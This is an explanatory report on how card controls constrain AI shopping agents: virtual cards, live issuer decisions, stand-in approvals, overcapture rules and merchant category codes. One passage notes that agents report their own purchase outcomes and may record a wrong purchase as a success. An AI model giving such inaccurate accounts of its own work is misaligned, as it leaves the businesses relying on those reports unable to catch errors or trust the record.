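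| Credential | Details tested | Details displayed or recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Link virtual card | Amount, single use, expiry | Seller's name and address, reason for buying, line items |
| Shared Payment Token through Link | Seller, amount | Reason for buying, line items |
| Visa and Mastercard agent tokens | Agent's registration (Mastercard); spending limit and approved merchants (Visa) | Evidence of what the customer asked for |
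| AP2 payment mandate | Payee, amount, budget, recurrence and date, by software that verifies the mandate | Products, in a linked checkout record |

In 2000, ShopSafe could already limit most of the tested details. The main additions are the agent's identity and a record of what the buyer wanted.

### The dispute over Chase cards

In November 2026, JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents that tried to shop with a card number a customer had given them, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. They could also complete purchases with Stripe's one-time virtual cards.

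Chase presumably has to infer from other signs that an agent typed the number. Ferraro notes that most fraud systems treat automated purchasing as suspicious. Unlike a spending limit, Chase's block can therefore stop an agent from buying exactly what the customer wanted, at the right price and from the right seller.

Link charges a payment method the customer has saved and gives the agent a one-time card number to enter at the shop instead of the customer's own. The shop's payment request goes to the issuer of the one-time card, while the customer's bank presumably receives a charge from Link. If so, the bank may never receive the shop's category code, which a category block on the customer's own card relies on. The same problem arises with other intermediaries.

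Merchants complained that Stripe's one-time card counts as a commercial card, which costs more to accept than a consumer card. Each extra percentage point would cost a shop 50 cents on a $50 order. In the early 2000s, Visa had offered merchants a small discount to adopt its preferred security system. With Stripe's card, merchants pay extra to accept a card whose limits mainly protect the buyer, and some may decide that the additional sales aren't worth the extra cost.

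Chase seems concerned with who controls the agent's access. In October its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents move money or pay bills from customer accounts (PYMNTS, *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). By December it was in talks with leading technology firms to build its cards into their agents (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents*, 2026). Gazete Oksijen's *'Satın al' demenize gerek yok* attributes the bank's caution to security and fraud risks, and reports wider industry fears about returns and legal liability. Commercial rivalry may also play a part, since Stripe has taken a leading position in agent payments (Yang, *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*).

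American Express instead gives payment credentials only to verified agents and checks the cardholder's identity first, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026). It also offers protection against agent errors. Asked what this protection would cost, an executive named Gebb said agents would improve and confident customers would spend more on the network.

### How often the limits fail

Product documents are good evidence of how a company designed a limit, but the older ones have little more information than today's about how often it fails. Steve Furman, a Discover marketing director, told Digital Transactions in 2004 that single-use numbers had eliminated online card fraud for the people who used them. After two months with the same technology, Allied Irish Banks had no evidence yet that it reduced fraud. Neither company reported how many legitimate purchases failed.

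Stripe invites agents to report whether each purchase succeeded, was blocked or was abandoned, using labels such as "payment_declined" and "captcha". These reports could give better figures on how often one-time cards fail at checkout, although reporting is optional and agents write the reports themselves. The reports would miss many purchases that the card should not have allowed, because an agent that bought the wrong cartridge would probably record a success.

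## Developer documentation on what an issuer can see at approval

Single-use cards and seller locks follow rules set before the purchase. With real-time decisioning, a company's own server checks each payment live and can also use records that change between purchases, such as whether the agent has already paid for an order.

### From the request to the answer

The server doesn't deal with the card network directly. A card platform, such as Stripe, Increase, Lithic, Marqeta or Adyen, handles the issuer's side of the payment:

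1. The merchant's acquirer sends the authorization request over the network to the card platform.
2. The platform runs its own checks. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* lists three: enough funds, an active card, and the card's stored spending controls. If one fails, Stripe declines the purchase without contacting the company's server.
3. The platform sends the server the amount, the merchant's details and any notes that the company attached to the card.
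4. The server approves or declines. If the merchant supports it, the server can also approve part of the amount.
5. The platform passes the answer back to the network.

Because Stripe applies the stored controls first, a live rule can usually only make a card stricter. If a card allows only office-supply stores but the right supplier has an electronics code, Stripe would decline the purchase before it reached the company's server. To let the server approve such purchases, the company has to loosen the stored control, which leaves the card with less protection if the server fails.

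Lithic's *Auth Stream Access (ASA)* describes a similar order. In Increase's *Real-time decisions*, the balance check comes after the server's answer, so a company can keep the account for an agent's card empty and transfer in the exact amount during the decision. If the approval arrives too late, Increase declines the purchase, and the money stays in the card's account until the company moves it back.

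Wise, a money transfer company that also issues cards, says Visa and Mastercard allow 5 to 7 seconds for an authorization request. A company that approves or declines card payments on its own server gets only part of that time. Adyen's *Use relayed authorisation* lists a 2-second limit. Lithic waits up to 6 seconds but recommends answering within 3, because the merchant's side is more likely to void a payment if approval takes longer.

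A late response can also leave the company's records wrong. In an example from Marqeta's *Managing Timeouts*, a server approves a $100 payment a few seconds after Marqeta has declined it. Unless the server records the decline, it may count the $100 as spent and later block a purchase that was within budget.

| Platform | Time to answer | If no answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 2 seconds | Approves or declines, depending on the company's settings |
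| Adyen | 2 seconds | Approves or declines, as the company chooses |
| Wise | 2 seconds | Approves by default |
| Marqeta | 3 seconds | Declines, unless the company has set up a fallback |
| Increase | 4 seconds | Declines, unless the company has arranged otherwise |
| Lithic | 6 seconds | Declines |

Approving by default makes sense for a person at a till, who may have no other way to pay, but declining is probably the better default for an agent, which can often try again later. Approval by default is most dangerous when many agents buy at once, because the extra requests could slow the server that is supposed to check them.

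Some cards offer live approval only if the company asks for it. Bridge, whose cards draw on stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency), leaves it out by default because submitting the blockchain transaction takes too long.

Two seconds isn't long enough to ask a person. Increase allows more time when the merchant supports 3D Secure, an online security check. The server declines the first request and asks for extra authentication, the company sends the cardholder a one-time code, and the merchant submits a new request after the cardholder enters it. This involves a person only if the code goes to a phone or inbox that the agent can't read.

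### What the server can see

Stripe's *The Authorization object* and Lithic's documentation list far more fields than the sample request for the coffee order contains. The table shows the ones most relevant to an agent's purchase.

| Information | Does the server get it? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and currency | Yes | Gives only the total |
| Category code | Yes | Describes the merchant |
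| Merchant identifier | Yes | Can differ between card networks for the same merchant |
| Merchant descriptor | Usually | Unrelated companies can have similar names |
| City and country | Usually | Online merchants may put a web address or phone number in the city field |
| Address and security-code checks | If the merchant supplies the details | The address is the billing address |
| Fraud risk score | Often | Estimates fraud, not whether the buyer wanted the purchase |
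| The company's notes on the card | Yes | Contain only what the company already knew |
| Basket and products | Generally no | Some travel and fuel purchases are partial exceptions |
| Delivery address | No | |
| Subscription terms | No | |
| The agent's reasoning | No | The company may have its own logs |

Most of the extra fields are meant to detect the use of stolen card details. Stripe suggests treating a low risk score, along with a matching address and security code, as a reason to approve. But an agent with the right card details will pass the address and security-code checks no matter what it buys. The server could also check the agent's logs, although an agent that misread a product page would probably record the same mistake there.

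The request does contain some clues about subscriptions. A service with a free trial may send a zero-dollar request to check that the card works. Stripe approves these requests by default if they pass basic security checks. Marqeta's *Gateway JIT Funding Messages* describes how a company's server can decline them, for example because the company hasn't authorized the retailer. Declining all of them would risk blocking legitimate uses, since merchants also check cards for other reasons.

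Since August 2025, Lithic's requests have also included a field showing who started the charge, according to Lithic's *New Transaction Initiator Field Available in ASA* (2025). A server could use that field to decline the $12 renewal of the ink plan while still allowing purchases that the agent starts. The server still couldn't see the plan's price or cancellation terms when the agent signed up. Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards, so letting the card expire doesn't reliably stop renewals. The company has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder.

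Travel is a partial exception to the lack of product data. Marqeta can pass on details of a flight or other transport if the merchant provides them. Stripe typically receives the type and quantity of fuel after the driver has filled the tank.

### Itemized data that arrives after the decision

The card industry calls itemized purchase data Level 3. In a sample record from Increase's *Card Purchase Supplements*, the merchant reports one coffee at $5, with a product code, shipping cost and destination postal code. A server would need this kind of information to tell coffee from whisky. However, Increase attaches the record to a settled purchase, and Visa sends the data separately from the approval request that the server must answer.

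Stripe's *The Transaction object* also puts purchase details on the later record and describes them as "optionally provided by the merchant". Merchants can sometimes supply the data earlier. The payment processor Worldpay accepts line items with both authorization and settlement requests, according to its *Corporate purchasing data (level 2 / level 3)*. Even so, the records at Increase and Stripe suggest that the buyer's server usually won't get them in time for approval.

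Many merchants have little reason to send the data. Worldpay says to submit it when the customer pays with a commercial or purchasing card, and that US merchants can then qualify for lower interchange fees. According to Stripe's *Payment line items*, the savings go to merchants whose pricing passes on the network's actual costs. A shop wouldn't get those savings if it pays a flat rate or if the customer uses a consumer card.

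Data that arrives after approval is still useful for checking purchases. If the whisky shows up in a Level 3 record, the company can return it and freeze the card before the agent orders more. Over many purchases, a company could also use these records to roughly estimate its over-permission rate, at least for merchants that send them. Some special-purpose checkouts test each product before payment, but they need merchants to take part.

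### A $99 request from a similar name

Stripe's sample with the "supplier_acme" note also tags the card with order 8821. Acme Supplies requests $99 under category code 5045, which covers computers and software. Suppose the order is for a particular keyboard and has a budget of $100.

One possible rule approves any charge up to $100 if the merchant's name contains "Acme". It would approve this request, but also one from an unrelated company called Acme Party Supplies.

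A second rule requires the merchant identifier to match one saved from an earlier purchase. If the company last paid Acme with a Visa card and the agent now has a Mastercard, the identifier may differ, and the rule would then decline a request even from the right supplier. The table compares the two rules for several $99 requests.

| Request for $99 | Name rule | Identifier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right keyboard, right supplier, saved identifier | Approved | Approved |
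| Right keyboard, right supplier, new identifier | Approved | Declined: false block |
| Purchase from Acme Party Supplies | Approved: over-permission | Declined |
| Wrong keyboard, right supplier, saved identifier | Approved: over-permission | Approved: over-permission |

The company could reduce false blocks by having a person review each new identifier and save the genuine ones. Stripe is also testing a service for US card programs that matches merchants against a database. Stripe's *Enriched merchant data* describes an ID that stays the same across a company's locations and a confidence score for the match, which is 93.6 in a sample Walmart purchase. The data may be missing or wrong, so the company still needs a rule for merchants that the service doesn't recognize. The service also identifies only the merchant, so it wouldn't prevent an agent from buying the wrong keyboard.

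The server can also use the order number to check whether the agent has already paid for order 8821 and decline a second charge, which would stop the agent that placed the same order forty times. The rule has to allow for repeat requests that aren't second purchases, though. Lithic may occasionally send the same request twice after a connection problem. A merchant can also ask to increase an earlier authorization, and Increase warns companies to check for this before treating a request as a new purchase.

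Zmuda makes a much stronger claim for real-time decisions. A delivery platform that gives couriers cards to buy groceries needs to guarantee that "each card buys what it was issued for, and nothing else", and Zmuda says companies can enforce this through Increase's real-time decisions. Later in the article, however, Zmuda recommends treating a category code as "a strong hint rather than a verdict".

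Zmuda's claim is strongest when the company already knows the exact price of a purchase. Zmuda's sample request is for $145.50 at a Safeway. If the customer's order comes to exactly that, the server can decline any other total, including one from a courier who adds a $12 bottle of wine. Few other baskets would cost $145.50. But a legitimate substitution would usually change the total too, and the server would wrongly decline it.

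A supplier's quote for the keyboard provides an independent total to check the agent's charge against. If the agent instead takes the expected total from the checkout page, the charge will match even when the basket is wrong. Checking for an exact price also won't catch a mix-up between the black and color ink cartridges, which both cost $32.

Live decisions can therefore make up for some of the coarseness of category codes, but only by using what the company already knows about its orders and suppliers, since they add no information about the basket. PYMNTS's *Lithic Says Everything Payments Assumes About Shopping Is About to Break* (2026), based on an interview with Lithic's product chief, Robin Gandhi, describes the hard part of agent payments as proving what the agent was allowed to buy "without overexposing merchant data". Sending every basket to the card issuer would show it what the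 agent is buying, but merchants may not want to share that much.

### Stand-in processing

When the company's server doesn't answer, the card platform can approve or decline the purchase in its place. If the network can't reach the platform, the network can decide. Both are forms of stand-in processing, and neither runs the company's custom rule.

Marqeta's *Commando Mode* documents a fallback of the first kind. The company chooses in advance which spending controls will apply during an outage. If it hasn't set up an equivalent of the supplier check for order 8821, the card loses that check. One setting lets payments go through on suspended cards, so a company that relies on freezing a card to stop a misbehaving agent should make sure this setting is off.

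Commando Mode can take over automatically for a single payment, or a company can switch it on manually before planned downtime. Marqeta's *Types of error handling* says the manual version approves all transactions for the chosen period, but the main documentation refers to decisions based on defined business rules. A company would therefore want to confirm with Marqeta which limits still apply.

Lithic recommends that companies run custom rules on Lithic's systems where possible. It designs those systems for 99.999 percent availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. This reduces the risk from an outage on the company's own server, but it doesn't help if the network can't reach Lithic.

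In that situation the network applies its own process. Visa traditionally used rules the issuer had set in advance, and later developed a version that uses neural networks trained on billions of historical records. Neither version would normally take into account the company's notes about order 8821, and a card created an hour ago for one purchase has almost no history for a model to use.

The network can also approve a payment that the platform has declined. Adyen's *Scheme advice* gives an example in which Adyen refuses a $40 payment, the network then authorizes it, and Adyen changes the payment's status and reserves the $40. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* describes a case in which Stripe declines a payment but can't get its response to the network, which approves it. Stripe reserves no money, but the merchant may still be able to collect the payment.

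Stand-in processing sometimes affects many cards at once. On October 21, 2025, Visa payments in North America stopped reaching Marqeta, according to a copy of Marqeta's status updates published by IsDown (2025), a site that tracks outages. Visa reversed the change that caused the problem, but some customers were still seeing stand-in decisions about 14 hours after the first update. IsDown's *STIPs on Multiple Card Networks* (2026) records another incident at Marqeta on June 3, 2026. The notices don't include the number of approved payments that a company's own rules would have declined.

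Marqeta tells the company about network approvals afterward and labels them in the transaction record. The company can compare those payments with its orders and try to cancel any unwanted purchase before the supplier ships it.

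## Network rules that let a charge settle above the approved amount

A card control checks the amount in the authorization request, but the merchant collects the amount in the clearing message. Visa and Mastercard let some merchants collect more than the issuer approved. A merchant can also collect more than the rules allow, leaving the issuer to dispute the charge afterward. A card with a $100 cap can therefore be charged $110, even when the issuer's systems work as designed.

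A charge can settle above the approved amount mainly when approval and clearing use separate messages. Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) also describes a single-message system, in which one message both approves and clears the charge, so there is usually no second amount.

### Estimates and additional requests

Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), a merchant labels each authorization request according to how certain it is of the total. It uses a final authorization when it knows the total and expects to complete the sale. The charge must then equal the approved amount and reach clearing within seven days. The merchant uses a preauthorization when the total is an estimate or the sale might fall through, for example because an item is out of stock. It then has 30 days to submit the charge.

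Visa's *Authorization and Reversal Processing Requirements for Merchants* (2023) lets any merchant request approval for an estimated amount. The estimate has to be genuine and can't include a margin for tips or damage. If the total grows, the merchant sends an incremental authorization, which is a request for the extra amount. Visa sets no limit on the number or size of these requests, and the customer doesn't have to be present. The merchant must warn the customer that more requests may follow. When an agent checks out, it receives this warning, and the company may never see it.

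A cap can still work here, because each incremental request gives the issuer another chance to decline. Suppose a hotel gets approval for $75 on a card with a $100 cap. If it then asks for $17 more, the issuer can approve the request, for a total of $92. If it asks for $30 more instead, the issuer can decline, because the total would be $105.

This works only if the issuer adds the requests together. An issuer that compared each one separately with a $100 limit would approve four requests of $75, or $300 in all. A single-use card that closes at the first approval would instead decline the extra $17, even though the buyer allowed $100. Both networks require merchants to include an identifier that links later requests to the first approval, so an issuer has the information to avoid either mistake.

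Mastercard doesn't let hotels, cruise lines or car rental companies charge more than the total amount approved. A rental company that finds a dent in the car has to submit a separate charge for it.

A single-use card can pay for an order that ships in several parcels if the store gets one approval for the whole order and collects the money in parts, which Mastercard allows. For a $50 order, the store could collect $30 when the first parcel ships and $20 when the second does, marking the last charge as final. The card fails if the store instead requests a new approval for each parcel, and the buyer can't choose which method the store uses.

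### Tips, fuel and charges without approval

In some trades, the merchant can charge more than the approved amount without requesting another approval. The table shows how much a merchant could collect after a $75 approval.

| Purchase | Extra amount allowed | Largest charge |
|---|---|---|
| US restaurant, Mastercard, including online orders | Tip of up to 30% | $97.50 |
| In-person purchase with a tip outside the US, Mastercard, without a PIN or contactless payment | Tip of up to 20% | $90.00 |
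| Online groceries, Visa | Up to 15% | $86.25 |
| Hotel or car rental, Mastercard | None without another approval | $75.00 |
| Online store, Mastercard final authorization | None | $75.00 |

The 30 percent allowance applies when both the card and the restaurant are in the US and the restaurant didn't label its request as final. Toast's restaurant help page *MasterCard*, updated in December 2025, still gives 20 percent for online and phone orders. A company should plan for the 30 percent in Mastercard's own rules.

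Under a Visa notice, online grocers can use the 15 percent allowance for a tip or an estimate that was too low. A grocer loses the allowance once it sends an incremental request. Visa has removed its tolerances for charges above the approved amount in the European Economic Area, according to Elavon's *Card brand changes February 2021* (2021). Online merchants there can use preauthorizations instead. The protection a cap gives therefore depends on the network, the trade and the country.

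The gap between the approved and settled amounts is widest at fuel pumps. In the US, a pump can send Mastercard a request for $1 before the amount of fuel is known. Mastercard advises issuers to reserve up to $175, or up to $500 on several types of corporate card. The $1 request would pass a $100 cap that was checked only against the requested amount. The rules also cover pump purchases started online, so an agent could make one through an app.

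The pump's acquirer must send the actual total within 60 minutes of the request. Visa has a similar message for automated pumps and planned to extend it to other service stations from October 24, 2026, according to a Visa notice (2026).

Partial approval can enforce a spending cap at some fuel pumps. If a pump supports partial approvals and requests authorization for its maximum of, say, $150, the issuer can approve only $100. Mastercard then bars the merchant from charging more than $100.

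Exchange rates can change the final amount even when the merchant charges the price it quoted. Suppose an agent buys something for €70 when a euro costs $1.07, so the issuer approves $74.90. If the charge settles later at $1.10 per euro, the company pays $77, which is $2.10 more than the issuer approved.

Some purchases never reach the issuer for approval. Mastercard lets the chip on a card approve purchases of up to $200, or up to a published local limit, without contacting the issuer. On planes, trains and ships without a connection, some merchants may complete a sale after the chip has declined it, although the acquirer then risks a chargeback. An agent that types a card number into a website can't use these exceptions, because they require a chip. The exceptions matter more if the company also gives the agent's owner a physical card on the same budget.

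In a force post, a merchant submits a charge for clearing without a valid approval, either because it never requested one or because the approval expired. Under Mastercard's rules, the approved amount counts as zero after the chargeback protection period, which lasts seven days for a final authorization and 30 for a preauthorization. The issuer must still accept a late charge if the account is in good standing. A shop that submits a $75 charge eight days after a final authorization may therefore get paid, but the approval no longer protects it from a chargeback.

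### Two purchases on a $100 card

Stripe's example of a $75 approval and a $92 charge shows how this affects a single-use card. Suppose the card has a cap of $100:

1. The merchant requests $75. The issuer approves the request, reserves the money and closes the card to new purchases.
2. The merchant submits a final charge of $92, usually within a day or two.
3. The issuer matches the charge to the earlier approval and pays the acquirer $92.

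Closing the card doesn't stop the final charge, because the merchant doesn't send a second authorization request. The charge is still below the cap, but the company has paid $17, or about 23 percent, more than the issuer approved.

Whether the company can get the $17 back depends on the merchant. A US restaurant taking a Mastercard could keep all of it as a tip. An online grocer using Visa's allowance could charge up to $86.25, so $5.75 of the $17 would be over the limit. An online store that sent Mastercard a final authorization would have no right to any of it.

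In another example, an agent orders lunch for the office from a US restaurant, and the issuer approves $90 on a Mastercard with the same $100 cap. Somebody then adds a $22 tip, so the final charge is $112. The tip is about 24 percent of the approved amount, which the network allows, and the company pays $12 more than its cap.

If a network allows a tolerance *t*, a cap of *C* on the approved amount permits a final charge of up to *C* × (1 + *t*). With a 30 percent tolerance for tips, a $100 cap permits a final charge of up to $130. To guarantee a final charge of no more than $100, the company would have to set the cap at $76.92. But the card would then decline an $85 lunch with a $10 tip, even though the $95 total is within the budget.

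An issuer could instead include the possible tip when it checks a purchase against the cap. Mastercard allows a US issuer to reserve the approved amount plus the 30 percent tolerance, so when the restaurant requests $90, the issuer could compare $117 with the cap. This gives the same protection as a lower cap but would affect only restaurant purchases.

The issuer normally pays the acquirer first and then charges the company's account. If the network allows the charge to exceed the approved amount, the company pays the difference. Otherwise, the issuer can try to recover the difference through a chargeback. A company that funds each card with the exact approved amount, as some do through Increase, could therefore still owe money. If the account holds $75 and the charge settles at $92, the balance would presumably fall to minus $17.

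### Running totals and released holds

Suppose instead that the card is reusable and has a $100 monthly limit. The issuer would normally count $75 against the limit when it approves the purchase, then replace that with $92 when the charge clears. The agent would have $25 left after approval and $8 after clearing.

If the issuer can't match the two messages, it may count both and show total spending of $167. The card would then block further purchases until the issuer released the $75 hold. Visa warns that missing or mismatched identifiers can cause longer or duplicate holds.

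The networks are trying to make matching more reliable. For October 2025, Mastercard scheduled a new identifier that stays the same from approval to clearing. From October 23, 2026, Mastercard also requires US and Canadian issuers to be able to receive matching data in clearing messages, according to Marqeta's *October 2026 card network articles under development* (2026).

When a merchant cancels a sale or charges less than expected, it generally has 24 hours to reverse the unused approval. On Mastercard's network, the issuer must release the hold within 60 minutes of matching the reversal. If the merchant does nothing, the issuer must release the hold once the seven-day or 30-day protection period ends.

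Visa's guide gives merchants seven days to complete most online purchases and 31 days for hotels, car rentals and cruises. Visa also sells an extension that keeps an approval valid for up to 30 days. Increasing the approved amount doesn't extend the time limit under Visa's guide, but a further preauthorization does under Mastercard's rules.

These rules cover money reserved in the account. A card program can decide separately whether a released hold also restores the agent's spending limit. If it does, a late charge can push spending past the limit:

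| Day | Event | Amount counted toward the $100 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issuer approves $75 at a shop | $75 |
| 8 | Shop hasn't charged the card, so the issuer releases the hold | $0 |
| 9 | Agent buys something else for $80 | $80 |
| 10 | Shop submits its $75 charge | $155 |

If the goods arrived, the company probably owes the shop the $75 anyway. The company could avoid the overspend by keeping the first order in its own records until the shop charges for it or cancels it. But an agent that checks only the card's available limit would find enough left for another purchase.

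Both networks also discourage the $1 test requests that can use up a single-use card. Mastercard generally bars them and provides a zero-dollar check instead, while Visa charges a fee for some unsettled test requests in the US. A merchant that follows these rules is less likely to close an agent's card by accident.

### Subscriptions after a card closes

Subscription renewals, such as those for the $12-a-month ink plan, are merchant-initiated transactions, which the seller starts under an earlier agreement with the buyer. Closing a card should stop a renewal if the seller asks the issuer for approval, but replacing the card may not stop it.

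An account updater is a service that sends a customer's new card number or expiry date to merchants that have stored the old details. If a company replaces an agent's card because the number has leaked, the updater could pass the new details to the seller of the ink plan, and the renewals would continue. A network token, which the merchant stores in place of the card number, can have the same effect because the network can link it to the new card without the merchant changing anything.

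These services are a routine part of card acceptance. PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025) lists Visa Account Updater, a real-time version of it and Visa Digital Credential Updater in the same bundle as address and security-code checks. Visa also markets a service to merchants that is meant to get more merchant-initiated charges approved. Most customers benefit, since they don't want their electricity payment to fail when a bank sends them a new card. But a company that replaced a card partly to get rid of an unwanted subscription wants that subscription's next charge to fail.

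A single-use number that closes without a replacement is safer because the updater has no new number to send. For a reusable card, the company should ask whether the issuer reports replacements to updaters and whether old tokens will work with the new card.

When an issuer declines a charge with a code such as "invalid card number" or "expired card", Mastercard bars an online merchant from retrying the same transaction with the same number and expiry date. The ban doesn't cover a new number from an account updater service, and next month's renewal is arguably a new transaction.

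Visa (2024) has separate rules for Visa Account Updater and for its Stop Payment Service, which lets issuers block further charges from a particular merchant. Such a block may work better than replacing the card when the charge is an unwanted renewal.

Stripe offers spending controls but still tells companies to track "over-captures, and force captures" along with ordinary charges and refunds. A tip, a late charge or a renewal may therefore push a company's loss above the limit on its dashboard.

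### Disputes and controls at clearing

To dispute the extra $17 through Stripe, the company gives "no valid authorization" as the reason and states both amounts. It can dispute only the excess and leave the approved $75 alone. After creating the dispute, the company must also submit it before Stripe sends it to the card network. If an agent prepares disputes for a person to review and nobody looks at them, the company could miss the 110-day deadline.

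Filing these disputes automatically, as Stripe suggests, could save time on small amounts, but a settlement above the approved amount doesn't by itself show that the merchant broke a rule. Stripe gives restaurant tips as one reason the two amounts can differ. If the $92 charge came from a US restaurant and included a $17 tip, a dispute over the missing authorization would probably fail.

Mastercard requires its members to bring chargebacks in good faith and only after carefully reviewing the rules and the available information. An automated system would need to check at least the network, the merchant's category and country, and the applicable tolerance. If the restaurant had charged $105 after a $75 approval, it would have exceeded its $97.50 limit by $7.50, and according to Toast's description of the process, the issuer could have charged back only that excess.

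Comparing amounts also misses some bad charges. If a supplier gets approval for $75, ships goods worth $50 and still charges $75, the amounts in the two payment messages match. The company would have to compare the charge with the delivery and dispute it on other grounds.

A control at clearing could catch an excessive charge without waiting for a dispute. Mastercard (2026) says its Clearing Controls, introduced in 2025, apply a virtual card's checks at clearing as well as authorization. The July 2026 enhancements let companies and payment platforms block invalid transactions, apply more precise controls and manage the timing of payments. A separate feature, Issuer Enforced Controls, lets a bank set basic limits, including spending limits and validity periods, when someone creates a virtual card.

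Citi already uses both features, and Mastercard expected it to roll them out globally later in 2026. Mastercard doesn't specify which fields the clearing checks use or what makes a transaction invalid, so it is unclear whether the checks would stop a $92 charge after a $75 approval or only a charge above the card's $100 cap. Mastercard also doesn't explain how the controls treat permitted tips. If they blocked the $112 lunch, the restaurant might go unpaid for food it had already delivered.

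Rulebooks show which excess charges the networks allow, but neither Visa nor Mastercard appears to publish the share of purchases that settle above the approved amount. Mastercard says virtual cards have less than one-fifth the fraud rate of other cards, but an overcharge by a genuine merchant may not count as fraud.

Mastercard charges a fee when a final authorization doesn't equal the cleared amount, according to Evolved's *Mastercard Transaction Processing Excellence Program*. The industry blog CardTraq (2026) reports that force posts have become a noticeable cost for acquirers since Mastercard's spring 2026 changes. These mismatches evidently happen often enough for a network to charge for them, but the fees don't show how many raise the cardholder's bill. A company could measure this for its own agents by comparing each approval with the final charge and recording which differences were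 permitted tips, exchange-rate changes or errors.

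## Rules and measurements on how accurate category codes are

The amount of a purchase can change after approval, but a merchant's category code usually stays the same from one purchase to the next. If the code is wrong, a category rule on an agent's card will usually repeat the same error at that merchant.

A code can mislead an issuer in three ways. It may be correct but too broad to reveal much about a purchase. It may be wrong because somebody was careless or because the merchant's business has changed. Or the merchant may have obtained a false code on purpose, usually to pay lower fees or hide what it sells. The first two problems result largely from the way acquirers assign codes.

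### How acquirers choose a code

Merchant category codes come from the international standard ISO 18245. Visa and Mastercard each keep their own list based on it, and the two lists mostly overlap, according to Tagada's *What Is Merchant Category Code (MCC)?*, a glossary page from a company that sells payment-routing software. Merchants usually propose a code, but the acquirer or payment provider decides (G2 Risk Solutions, *MCCs*, 2025).

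Visa defines a merchant's main business by annual sales. A shop that sells books, stationery, newspapers and CDs is a bookstore if books bring in the most money, and it can use the bookstore code for everything. Codes for "miscellaneous" businesses, which usually end in 99, are a last resort for merchants that fit nowhere else. Several other rules affect what an agent's card can buy:

| Visa's rule | Example | Effect on a category rule |
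|---|---|---|
| A merchant may give each line of business its own code, but usually doesn't have to | An online shop that mainly sells shoes (5661) may add the luggage code (5948) | A luggage-only card works at one such shop and fails at another |
| A separate business on the same premises needs its own code | A flower shop in a hotel uses the florist code (5992) | A hotels-only card declines the flowers |
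| Fuel pumps have their own code | A service station uses 5542 at the pump and 5541 at the till | A pumps-only card fails if the driver pays inside |
| A large travel company with its own code must use it | United Airlines uses 3000 for tickets, bags and purchases on board | A card that allows only 4511, the general airline code, declines United |
| A high-risk line of business needs its own code, however little it sells | A general online shop uses 5912 for its pharmacy sales | A pharmacy block stops those sales and leaves the rest |

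Visa's manual isn't entirely consistent about businesses that share premises. One passage requires a separate code if a business has its own name, area or tills, while another requires one only if it has all three. A supermarket juice counter with its own till but no name of its own could therefore get either a restaurant code or the supermarket's code.

Direct-marketing codes can cause a false block even when the acquirer has followed every rule. They describe how a merchant sells, for example by catalog, mail or telephone, regardless of what it sells. Suppose the agent looking for a black ink cartridge finds the right one at a catalog business. That merchant has to use a direct-marketing code, so a card that allows only office-supply and electronics stores would decline the purchase. Adding the direct-marketing code would allow it, but would also allow purchases from catalog sellers of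 vitamins or jewelry. Selling online doesn't seem to be enough to make a merchant a direct marketer, since Visa's example puts an online shoe shop under shoe stores.

The same merchant can also have different codes on different networks. Global Payments' *Understanding MCC codes and their impact on your business* says that a shop selling only car tires will probably get the same code everywhere, but that codes can vary. The networks' rules allow for this variation. Visa ranks a merchant's lines of business by sales, while Mastercard asks for the code that "most reasonably and fairly describes the merchant's primary business", in a rule quoted in LegitScript's *What Are Merchant Category Codes (MCCs)?*. A purchase that goes through on a company's Visa card may therefore be declined on a Mastercard with the same category rule.

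### Correct codes that reveal little

Zmuda gives the example of a 200,000-square-foot store that sells tires, prescriptions, milk and life insurance. If groceries make up 45 percent of its sales, household goods 30 percent and electronics 25 percent, the acquirer correctly gives it the grocery code, and a groceries-only card can also buy the household goods and electronics. If household goods later overtake groceries, the store should get a different code, and the card will then be declined there even for groceries.

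Some codes are much broader than others. A café, a food truck and a hotel banquet hall can all share the restaurant code, while furriers, wig shops and snowmobile dealers each have their own. A company can therefore use category codes to limit a card to snowmobile dealers, but not to separate office lunches from other restaurant spending.

A survey of coding accuracy would count the superstore's grocery code as correct. Even if it found every code correct, it would not show how often a category rule approves unwanted purchases.

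### Codes that are out of date

Companies often restrict a driver's fuel card to 5542, the code for fuel pumps. When electric vehicle charging networks began to spread, they had no code of their own, and some acquirers filed the chargers under 4900, the code for utilities. A company with electric vans then had to either leave 4900 off the card's list of allowed codes, which blocked legitimate charging, or add it, which also let the card pay electricity bills.

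The networks eventually introduced 5552 for vehicle charging, but many chargers kept their old codes. According to Zmuda, a change often requires the acquirer to reclassify the merchant in its main systems and then update the payment terminal at the charging station. An independent station owner has no financial reason to request this to make another company's cards work. A company may therefore have to allow both 5552 and the old codes for a long time.

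New trades can go years without their own code. According to LegitScript, Mastercard expects a new general code to cover at least $10 million a year in projected card sales and a type of merchant distinct from other industries, but it can make an exception where its systems need to identify the transactions. Visa added a code for gun shops (5723) only in its April 2024 manual. G2 Risk Solutions' *MCC Verify* (2025) gives a gun shop filed under hardware as an example of a wrong code.

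A correctly assigned code can also become wrong when the merchant's business changes. In another of G2's examples, an online cosmetics seller starts offering a seven-day free trial that turns into a monthly subscription. The seller should move to 5968, the code for subscription merchants. Until it does, a card that blocks 5968 will still approve the trial, which is the sort of purchase the ink cartridge buyer wanted to rule out. Visa describes a beauty salon whose code becomes wrong as its spa gradually outsells its hairdressing.

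Visa "strongly recommends" periodic reviews of merchants' codes and can require corrections. Tagada says acquirers don't actively check codes after signing up a merchant, and warns merchants that a new acquirer assigns a code afresh instead of copying the old one. An agent's card could therefore stop working at a regular supplier after the supplier changes acquirers.

A code can also change meaning while the merchant stays the same. Visa's October 2025 manual extended the pharmacy code to pet pharmacies. Ramp bars its agents from pharmacies, so an agent buying medicine for a farm's dogs could have its purchases declined once the acquirer updates the seller's code. The same edition created codes for the airline Air Baltic (3304) and 13 hotel brands, and more codes followed in April 2026, according to Marqeta. A company that allows airlines by listing their codes therefore has to keep adding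 to the list. The October manual also added a rule that a merchant with several websites selling distinct goods must use the right code for each site.

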